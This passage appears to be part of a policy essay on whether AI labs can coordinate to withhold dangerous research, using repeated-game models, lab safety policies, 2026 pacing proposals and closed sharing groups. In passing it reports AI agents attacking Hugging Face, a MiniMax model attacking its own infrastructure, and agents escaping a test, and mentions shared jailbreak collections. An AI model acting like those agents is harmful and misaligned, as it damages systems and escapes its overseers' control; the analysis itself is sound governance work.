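A coalition can also try to slow outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members restrict research that contributes to frontier AI, as well as its publication. Members would try to keep the technology from countries that stay out and, if that fails, disrupt their projects. Chip controls could slow outsiders' discovery of findings that need frontier compute, but would do little about a method that a student can test on a rented machine.

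Labs outside the coalition may also start to publish less without any agreement to do so. DeepSeek and MiniMax have become more cautious about releasing weights, although they still publish their methods. If Chinese labs began withholding findings of the first kind and published 0.1 a year instead of 1, American withholding would lengthen the average wait from 11 months to 24. The US-only coalition would then gain 13 months instead of 2.6.

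## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

Conditional restraint means withholding findings only for as long as named rivals do the same. An American lab has a reason to adopt it because American withholding would gain far more time if Chinese labs withheld too. This can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the labs expect to face each other again. A lab that had to decide only once would publish, but one that expects to meet the same rivals again has a reason to withhold, since publishing today may end their restraint tomorrow.

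### How repetition changes the dilemma

Suppose two labs each make a comparable finding every quarter and play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier each time. Both withhold until one publishes, and from then on both publish everything. Let δ be the weight a lab puts on next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. It is below 1 if the lab is impatient or thinks there may be no next quarter.

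A lab that keeps withholding gets R every quarter. A lab that starts publishing gets T until its rival responds, *L* quarters later, and P from then on. Its weighted average payoff is therefore (1 − δ^*L*)T + δ^*L*P. Withholding is at least as good when R is no smaller than that, which means

δ^*L* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the rival responds in the next quarter, δ must be at least 0.5. If it takes a year to respond (*L* = 4), δ must be at least 0.84.

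A lab that sees a 10% chance each quarter that the contest will end, and is otherwise perfectly patient, has a discount factor δ of 0.9. Restraint is then sustainable if the rival takes no more than six quarters to respond. At a 30% chance, the limit falls to one quarter. Labs that expect the decisive stage of AI development within a year or two are therefore poor candidates for this kind of cooperation.

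Publishing everything forever is also a drastic response to a breach, especially since a lab may mistake a university's independent discovery for a breach. The labs could instead publish for a few quarters and then resume withholding. If they start in the quarter after the breach, publishing for three quarters is enough to deter a lab when δ is at least 0.54, and two quarters are enough when δ is at least 0.62. One quarter is not enough for any lab that discounts the future at all.

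Restraint is possible, but not guaranteed, when two labs repeatedly choose whether to publish. If each expects the other to always publish, each still does best by always publishing.

### The trouble with a single breakthrough

The calculation assumes a steady stream of similar findings, but AI research doesn't produce one. If δ is 0.9 and rivals respond in the next quarter, continued restraint is worth 30 to a lab, while publishing is worth the finding's immediate payoff plus 9. The lab will therefore withhold an ordinary finding with a payoff of 5 but publish a breakthrough with a payoff above 21. If the breakthrough also settles the contest, the lab has no later rounds in which to lose the benefits of restraint.

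Countries that raise tariffs against each other can lower them again, but a published finding stays public.

Threats to retaliate can also be hard to believe. A lab that withheld findings because they were dangerous would hurt itself and everyone else by publishing one in revenge. It may prefer to ignore a rival's breach, and a rival that knows this has less to fear. A threat to do something that releases nothing dangerous, such as ending other cooperation with the rival, is more credible.

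In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling suggested dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side risks much at once. Labs could agree on short publication embargoes and renew them, starting with findings of modest value. This would let them learn whether their rivals keep to the deal, but it wouldn't protect a finding worth more than all the rest.

### Two firms and a shared disaster

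A lab may also hold back because it fears a disaster that would ruin both it and its rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model when two profit-seeking firms would slow development without a government forcing them to.

Each firm can work at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total work it has done. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own work at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's work at full speed lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means moving along the threshold at speed *g*, which carries no risk.

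Suppose, for example, that *g* is 0.5, α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 a year, and the risk is constant above the threshold. Profits grow at 0.2 a year if both firms race and at half that rate if both pace. Racing therefore adds 0.1 a year to growth, and both firms prefer it as long as the rate of disaster is below 0.1 a year. If a leader's rival will race regardless, the leader loses half the growth from its own work, or 0.2 a year, by slowing to the threshold's speed, so it slows only if the rate of disaster is above 0.2 a year.

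These are the model's two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which produce three regions. The last column of the table shows how long new capabilities can stay hidden before pacing breaks down, calculated with the paper's formula for hidden capabilities and a discount rate of 0.3 a year.

| Rate of disaster per year | If capabilities are visible | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
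|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Only racing lasts | Pacing fails in any case |
| 0.11 | Either can last | 6 months |
| 0.12 | Either can last | 13 months |
| 0.15 | Either can last | 3.1 years |
| Above 0.20 | Only pacing lasts | No limit |

In the top row, both firms make more by racing, even after allowing for the disaster, so they don't face a dilemma. Only the public is worse off, and the firms in the model don't take its losses into account. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about those losses would find it easier to slow down.

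The cases in the middle rows resemble a stag hunt. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but each will pace only if it expects the other to do the same. In one numerical example, a leader slows down until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout, but that is enough to deter it from slowing down. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rose to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.1, because the firms would give up less by moving at the threshold's speed.

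If each firm sees at once what the other is doing and the risk stays below the upper cutoff, a threat to race forever after any breach sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. This matches the condition for repeated play, since δ^*L* approaches 1 as the delay shrinks.

The threat is weaker when capabilities are hidden, because a firm that races unseen for six months keeps a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When capabilities are hidden, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to race at every level of risk. Outside evaluators who work inside a firm and report on its internal progress would shorten the time it can race unseen.

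### From speed to publication

Rivals can detect a forbidden paper more easily than a secret burst of development, so the table's warning about delay applies mainly to labs that quietly share a finding with a partner or a military.

The other differences are less helpful. The temptation to publish doesn't come from gaining a lead, so the model's profit formula doesn't describe it. Firms above the threshold can stop and wait for safety to catch up, but a lab can't take back a dangerous method it has already published. The model also has only two firms, while in practice a third party with no stake in the deal can publish the same finding.

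The idea of a shared disaster applies best to AI publishing, but only for findings that would hurt the labs themselves if published, for example by letting criminals attack their systems or turning the public against all AI companies.

### What the labs' own conditions say

Several labs already have policies with clauses that depend on what rivals do. Such a clause invites reciprocity if a rival can tell what it would have to do and what it would get in return. A clause that only lists what the lab may do once a rival misbehaves is closer to permission for the lab to abandon its own restraint.

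OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most generous promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This offers a careful rival a large reward, but OpenAI decides who qualifies and leaves the details to later agreements. The promise also applies only at the end of the race, when the discount factor δ is lowest and OpenAI would be most tempted to find fault with the rival.

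In the Charter, OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. This restraint did not depend on what rivals did, so it gave them no reason to copy it.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These limits prevent two labs from repeatedly undercutting each other. But if every careful lab adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. If five labs kept safeguards at level 10 and a sixth released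 a system at level 4, all five could then drop to just above 4. The clause does not commit OpenAI to raising its safeguards when a rival raises its own.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The third version, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It would now delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts.

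Under its promise to delay, Anthropic would act like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who can reduce the danger by slowing down because nobody else is ahead. But the promise no longer binds Anthropic once a rival catches up, however careful that rival is. The promise to match competitors is more useful for reciprocity, because a rival that improves its safeguards can expect Anthropic to follow.

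Both companies' clauses on rivals cover safeguards, development and deployment, not publishing research. DeepSeek's tiers cover the same areas, and they relax when another lab has already released something just as dangerous.

### The calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the extract posted by Reece (2026), the letter said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. No one had yet made a conditional promise to slow down, and the signatories were asking for the means to make one.

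Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
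2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but the steps that would slow anyone down depend on what rivals do. This order fits the model, because evaluators shorten how long a company can cheat undetected.

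Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought the companies saw a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none would slow down without assurance that the others wouldn't exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint. Agreeing within a day took little effort, so it is weak evidence that any of the companies would slow down.

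Others objected to Anthropic being the one to propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial racing is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. There is some support for this suspicion in the model, where the cooperative outcome has the leader wait while the follower races to draw level, and both slow down only after that. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A follower has much less reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind than one that lets it catch up first.

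In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He rejected a complete halt, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) counts OpenAI among the companies that also want to pace AI development.

None of the three steps involves withholding a finding. The November essay favors publication in one respect, because Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety methods once a lab has published them. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for strong security to protect model weights, which does not settle what a lab should put in its papers.

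### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to computer systems. None of these terms restricts what a company may publish.

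The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it is one page long and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other". The reported terms give them little means to do so. Auditors' findings go to a committee of each company's own board, so OpenAI would not necessarily learn that Google had breached the accord. Trump planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord. If that board told signatories about one another's breaches, they could make their restraint conditional on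 those reports.

### How China responded

No Chinese lab signed the accord, and the first Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay were hostile. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun as saying on September 14 that fear-mongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance. He called for open and inclusive development. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University expected audits and tests to slow competitors more than the leaders.

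The newspaper is state-run and chose analysts who agreed with one another, but Amodei's essay gave them material for their argument. In it, he supported keeping export controls on advanced chips, called for stronger measures against distillation, and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger. From Beijing, this looks like a request to slow down while the United States keeps its advantages.

China has also bet on open models and is building its own governance body, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). Global Times, citing Hugging Face, puts Chinese models' share of downloads at 41%. If labs agreed to publish less, Chinese labs would therefore give up something that has brought them users, while American labs would mostly continue what they already do.

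The United States and China have still taken one small reciprocal step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around a state visit in September. Amodei welcomes the hotline in his November essay.

### Rivalry and shared danger

According to Fudenberg and Koh, the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen have made versions of the argument that a rival will press ahead. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI and urged the West to develop the technology as fast as it could. If China will advance regardless, an American slowdown gives up the lead without removing the danger. Promises to slow down don't help, because neither side can see inside the other's labs.

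This argument is about speed and doesn't apply to publication. Someone who wants the United States to win has good reason to keep American findings from China. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged labs to guard their algorithmic secrets, arguing that leaks would give China the American lead. Rivalry makes it hard to coordinate with China on withholding research from the public, but it can make an American lab more willing to withhold its own research alone.

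Katzke and Futerman hold that the race itself endangers both countries, so each would do better to stop if it could trust the other. Fudenberg and Koh more cautiously suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and cite Schelling for the view that rivals can restrain each other when both want to avoid the same outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat that each country could sabotage the other's data centres, which might stop a training run but can't undo the publication of a paper.

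Both camps could be right about different findings. In the model, cooperation fails if either side thinks disaster is unlikely enough, even if both are honest and can see what the other does. Beijing's talk of fear-mongering suggests that the two governments don't yet agree on how likely AI systems are to escape control. They are closer on crime. China's draft export controls cover AI that generates malicious code, and MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities after the model attacked its own infrastructure. When a finding is a working attack on software that both countries use, both can easily see the danger, and neither gives up a lead by withholding it.

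### A first reciprocal step on publication

A modest start would be a fixed embargo on one kind of finding, such as working attacks on widely deployed software. One lab could announce that it will withhold the details of such attacks for 90 days while maintainers repair the flaws, and that it will renew the policy only if named rivals adopt it by a certain date. OpenAI and Anthropic are already withholding their methods for finding weaknesses in cryptography now in use, so they could offer this with little change to their current practice. MiniMax could accept it and still publish papers like its November ones, which dealt with experimental designs and challenge problems.

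The announcement would need to specify what happens after a breach. If MiniMax published an attack early, the American labs might stop delaying their own papers on that flaw, because secrecy would no longer protect anyone. They might also suspend some other benefit for two or three quarters. They would keep withholding unrelated attacks, because releasing those in retaliation would be dangerous. This limited response would also let cooperation resume if the breach was a mistake. The labs could first use the incident hotline to ask whether a paper came from a participant or from somebody outside the deal.

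Rivals would notice a paper published early, but they couldn't tell what a silent lab was holding back or sharing with its government. The embargo wouldn't cover universities and independent researchers unless conferences and software maintainers asked them to follow the same rule. Software flaws suit a trial partly because many researchers already accept a delay of about 90 days. If one lab broke the embargo, the others would lose out on one flaw and could decide whether to continue when the next one came up.

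## Sharing research inside closed groups of labs and governments

A closed sharing group is a set of labs or governments that exchange findings and keep them from outsiders. Members keep much of the benefit of open research, while outsiders have to wait for the findings. If a member breaches the agreement, the group can punish it by expelling it, which doesn't require releasing anything dangerous.

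If four labs each make three useful findings a year, sharing gives each lab 12 findings to build on instead of three. A member expelled for publishing a shared finding would therefore lose access to nine findings a year, or 2.25 a quarter. With a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter, losing that access from next quarter onwards is equivalent to losing 2.25 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or about 20, findings today. The lab would publish only if it gained more than that.

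Expulsion is a weaker threat against a dominant lab. If one lab makes nine of the 12 findings each year and the others make one each, the leader loses access to three findings a year when it is expelled, while each of the others loses access to nine. The threat also fails if nobody can tell who leaked. A group can send each member a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy identifies its source, but this doesn't help when an employee explains the idea in conversation.

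### Whom to admit and what to share

Admitting a lab to the group means telling it about a secret method, but leaving it out can be riskier. An outside lab might have a 30% chance of finding and publishing the method within a year. If it would have only a 5% chance of leaking the method as a member, the group is better off admitting it. This reasoning doesn't apply if the danger is that the lab itself will use the method.

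A group also needs a clear rule about what members must share, because under a vague one each member can keep its best findings and contribute the rest. Someone has to vet the findings too, since a lab may describe a method as safety research when the method also makes models more capable. Gregory Breit's committee vetted uranium papers in 1940, but its members had no products to sell. An AI group could use outside reviewers, but then more people would learn of the findings.

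Finally, the group has to decide when a finding becomes public. It can set a date, or a condition such as the release of a software patch. The *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, outlines a scheme that sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers by danger: those for the public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep to itself.

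### How secrets leak

If each of *m* members independently leaks a secret with probability *p* in a year, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*mt*).

The table assumes that *p* is 5%.

| Members | Survives three months | Survives one year | Survives three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 86% | 63% |
| 6 | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| 12 | 86% | 54% | 16% |
| 50 | 53% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

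A closed group of twelve members can probably keep a software flaw secret for the three months it takes to fix, but it is unlikely to keep a training method secret for three years.

In practice, some members are more careful than others. If 11 members each have a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a year and a twelfth has a 30% chance, the secret has a 63% chance of staying within the group that year. Making the 11 careful members perfectly secure would raise that chance only to 70%, while removing the careless one would raise it to 90%.

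Whether a secret leaks can depend more on how many people know it than on how many organisations do. If each person has a 0.25% chance of leaking in a year, a lab that tells 20 people has about a 5% chance of a leak. Twelve such labs have 240 people who know, and the chance that none of them leaks that year is 55%. If each lab told only five people, that chance would rise to 86%, but fewer researchers could build on the finding. People also change jobs, and California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Moves between member labs reveal nothing new, but a researcher who joins a lab outside the group may take everything they know about the shared research.

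### The wartime atomic partnership

Britain and the United States formed a closed group to share research on the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists were ahead, and Britain responded coolly when President Roosevelt suggested a joint project. By early 1943 the Americans had overtaken them and sharply restricted what they would share. Roosevelt and Churchill restored the exchange with the Quebec Agreement in August 1943.

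Under the agreement, neither the United States nor Britain would pass information to a third party without the other's consent. A committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work. Scientists working on the same part of the problem could exchange results fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants needed separate arrangements. Britain let the American president decide what commercial advantages it would get after the war.

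The group kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British mission and gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. British officials had cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. But excluding Britain would not have protected the secret, because Theodore Hall, an American at Los Alamos, also passed information to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet project a year or two.

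People who had divided loyalties but were not Soviet spies also disclosed information. Several of Frédéric Joliot's former colleagues worked in the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, and in July 1944 they told Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, about the bomb. France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, but its scientists had helped to start the research.

The United States ended most of the sharing soon after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the exchange of much atomic information with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress voted on the act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb.

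The American restrictions of 1943 and 1946 came when the United States needed British help less than before. A lab that joins a group led by a stronger lab also risks being cut off once the leader needs it less. It may therefore keep a duplicate research programme, which reduces the savings from sharing. A binding contract would reduce this risk between companies, but it would offer less protection against a government, which can change its own law.

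### What today's groups share

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, is the closest thing to a closed sharing group among leading AI companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break in; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* summarises the terms.

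A member of the Frontier Model Forum can warn other members about what its model can do, but the Forum's published categories of shared information don't include the recipe for training it. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows recipients to use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. The purpose closest to ordinary model-building is making artificial training data to fix a known safety gap. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and the Forum plans a trial with non-member AI companies. The Forum reports improvements at its members but gives no figures.

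In April 2026 the exchange expanded to cover a commercial threat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that by November Moonshot AI had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work. Google had taken part in the exchange and Meta belongs to the Forum, so sharing information had not made the members equally hard to copy, and Moonshot needed only one good model that it could still reach.

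Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shares access to Claude Mythos Preview and some of what defenders learn by using it. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. It reports that partners have exchanged information and working methods, and it promised to share lessons with the whole industry. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations and said models of the same class would reach all customers within weeks. Partners can use Mythos Preview to find flaws, but they do not learn how Anthropic built it from having access.

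OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme admits far more people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a plan to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, with higher tiers for those who pass stricter checks. Users may not steal data, create malware or run destructive tests. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams that repair open-source software and critical systems. In May 2026, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

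Such a large programme can't depend on every user being honest. If each of 2,000 users has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model in a year, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. OpenAI can monitor how people use the model and close accounts, but a group that shares findings can't take them back, so it has to be much smaller or more careful.

Governments cooperate mainly on testing. An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The institutes have compared test methods and run joint exercises. The American and British institutes have also tested models together, including Kimi K3. This work helps them judge models built by others and does not require them to exchange training methods.

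Under their published terms, none of these groups shares research into making AI more capable. Their members compete with one another, and such research can change who wins. Secret arrangements may go further. The US National Security Agency reportedly wanted small teams to work on cryptographic weaknesses. These teams would form a closed group for dangerous findings, though the labs might share with the government and not with each other.

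### A network of democratic labs

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a group of publicly funded, non-profit labs in several democracies. The labs would study how to build safe AI and how to defend against AI that escapes human control or serves hostile people. They would share their work with one another but keep some of it secret, because an attacker who knew how a defence worked could look for a way around it. Bengio wanted several labs so that one lab's failure, or its capture by people seeking power, would not leave everyone else defenceless.

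Having several labs makes the network more resilient but makes its secrets harder to keep. If each of five labs has a 5% chance in a year of falling under bad control, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about one in three million. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that none leaks their shared secrets that year is only 77%. The network could reduce this problem by telling all its members about a danger but giving the details of each defence only to the labs that need them.

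A closed group can become a cartel. If the leading companies agreed to share a method that halves training costs and to withhold it from everyone else, new competitors would have to spend twice as much to build the same model. Public, non-profit labs have less reason than companies to do this, but companies may build their own institutions first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. Standards are not shared research, but competitors who write them together can also favour rules they already meet. The Frontier Model Forum tries to limit the danger through a narrow scope and legal protections designed to comply with competition law. A fixed publication date would also help, because members could not withhold a useful method indefinitely.

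A network limited to democracies could also lead China and its partners to form one of their own. Each bloc would then repeat research the other had already done, and neither could see how far the other had got. If Beijing also stopped its labs from publishing, American developers would lose the Chinese methods they now use.

Poorer countries have a different complaint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a "club" of technologically advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism others have made of the nuclear order. The harm depends on what the club withholds. A hospital in Nairobi gets a browser update that fixes a security flaw whether or not Kenya helped find the flaw, but it gets nothing from a secret method for training cheaper medical models. A group could answer part of the complaint by giving outsiders finished patches and access to useful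 models while keeping the dangerous details secret.

### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a deal in which a leader shares discoveries with a laggard that agrees to limit its development work, not its publishing. A leader that withholds its most dangerous findings could share less dangerous ones under such a deal to stop a rival from catching up on those it withholds.

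Both sides have to prefer the deal to a race, and whether they do can depend on the gap between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the dangerous technology first is worth 100 more than coming second. Under the deal, the leader is sure to come first but loses 10 because it gives up exclusive use of some discoveries. The laggard comes second but gains 20 because it gets tested technology without paying for the research. If the laggard would win a race with probability *p*, the leader gains 100*p* − 10 from the deal and the laggard gains 20 − 100*p*, so both prefer the deal only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.2.

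| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's gain from the deal | Laggard's gain from the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | −5 | 15 | The leader refuses |
| Medium | 15% | 5 | 5 | Both accept |
| Small | 30% | 20 | −10 | The laggard refuses |

The deal fails when the gap is large, because the leader has little to fear and won't give anything away, and when it is small, because the laggard would rather try to win. The lower limit on the gap depends on the prize being large. Lowering the prize to 40 in the example removes that limit, because the laggard would then accept whenever its chance of winning was below 50%. The leader would still offer the deal only if that chance was above 25%. The upper limit also disappears if the leader fears an accident in the laggard's programme more than it dislikes sharing, because it would then offer the deal however far behind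 the laggard was.

Money alone may not persuade the laggard to stop, because the leader would keep advancing and could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to be a threat. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

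The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. But shared technology can also help a weapons programme. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The problem is probably worse in AI, because a training method that improves a medical model may also improve a model that designs weapons.

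### Whether the bargain could include China

The bargain depends on how likely each government thinks China is to win a race, so the measured lag of Chinese models doesn't establish whether the gap is in the workable range. If Beijing put the chance at 30% and Washington at 5%, both would refuse the deal in the table.

The United States would also have to offer something that Chinese labs can't already get through distillation or their own research. Advanced chips would be a more attractive offer, but they are the advantage American supporters of export controls most want to keep. China would have to restrain more than a dozen organisations that build powerful models and prevent them from publishing what the United States shared. Otherwise, the research would soon be available worldwide.

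Judging by nuclear history, China might not accept an offer that left the United States permanently ahead. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. By that reasoning, the United States and China are more likely to agree on keeping dangerous AI from third parties than on which of them should stop.

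### Safety findings that rivals could exchange

Exchanging safety findings requires much less, because neither side has to give up the race. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited if the Soviet Union used the locks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that sharing such safety measures would also signal a wish to avoid a race. It adds that if one state found a way to make AI reliably follow human intentions and shared it, others would probably adopt it. That is plausible if the method has few drawbacks, but a rival might ignore one that made its models much slower.

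A simple weapons lock is easier to share than a complex safety system, because engineers from both sides may need to work closely together before the recipient can use the complex one. Each side then risks revealing how its own weapons work. An AI lab would face this problem if it helped a rival install tools for reading a model's internal workings, since it might have to discuss the model's design.

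*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies shared protocols and methods for verifying what others are doing with AI as promising areas for cooperation. A method for checking that a data centre is not running a forbidden training job works better when both sides understand and trust it, and it doesn't make a model more capable. The two sides could also exchange accounts of accidents, such as how a group of agents escaped from a test, with the details of the software flaws removed. *Agreements Have a Clock* goes further by considering an agreement that commits the follower to use the leader's safety research.

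Other safety findings are poor candidates for sharing. A collection of jailbreaks helps a developer repair its models, but it also helps anyone attack models that still have the same weaknesses. Detailed tests for biological dangers may contain the knowledge that labs want to keep from terrorists. American companies can exchange such material through the Frontier Model Forum because they have legal agreements and a common government. Chinese and American labs have neither, so they would do better to start with findings that would do little harm if the other side published them.
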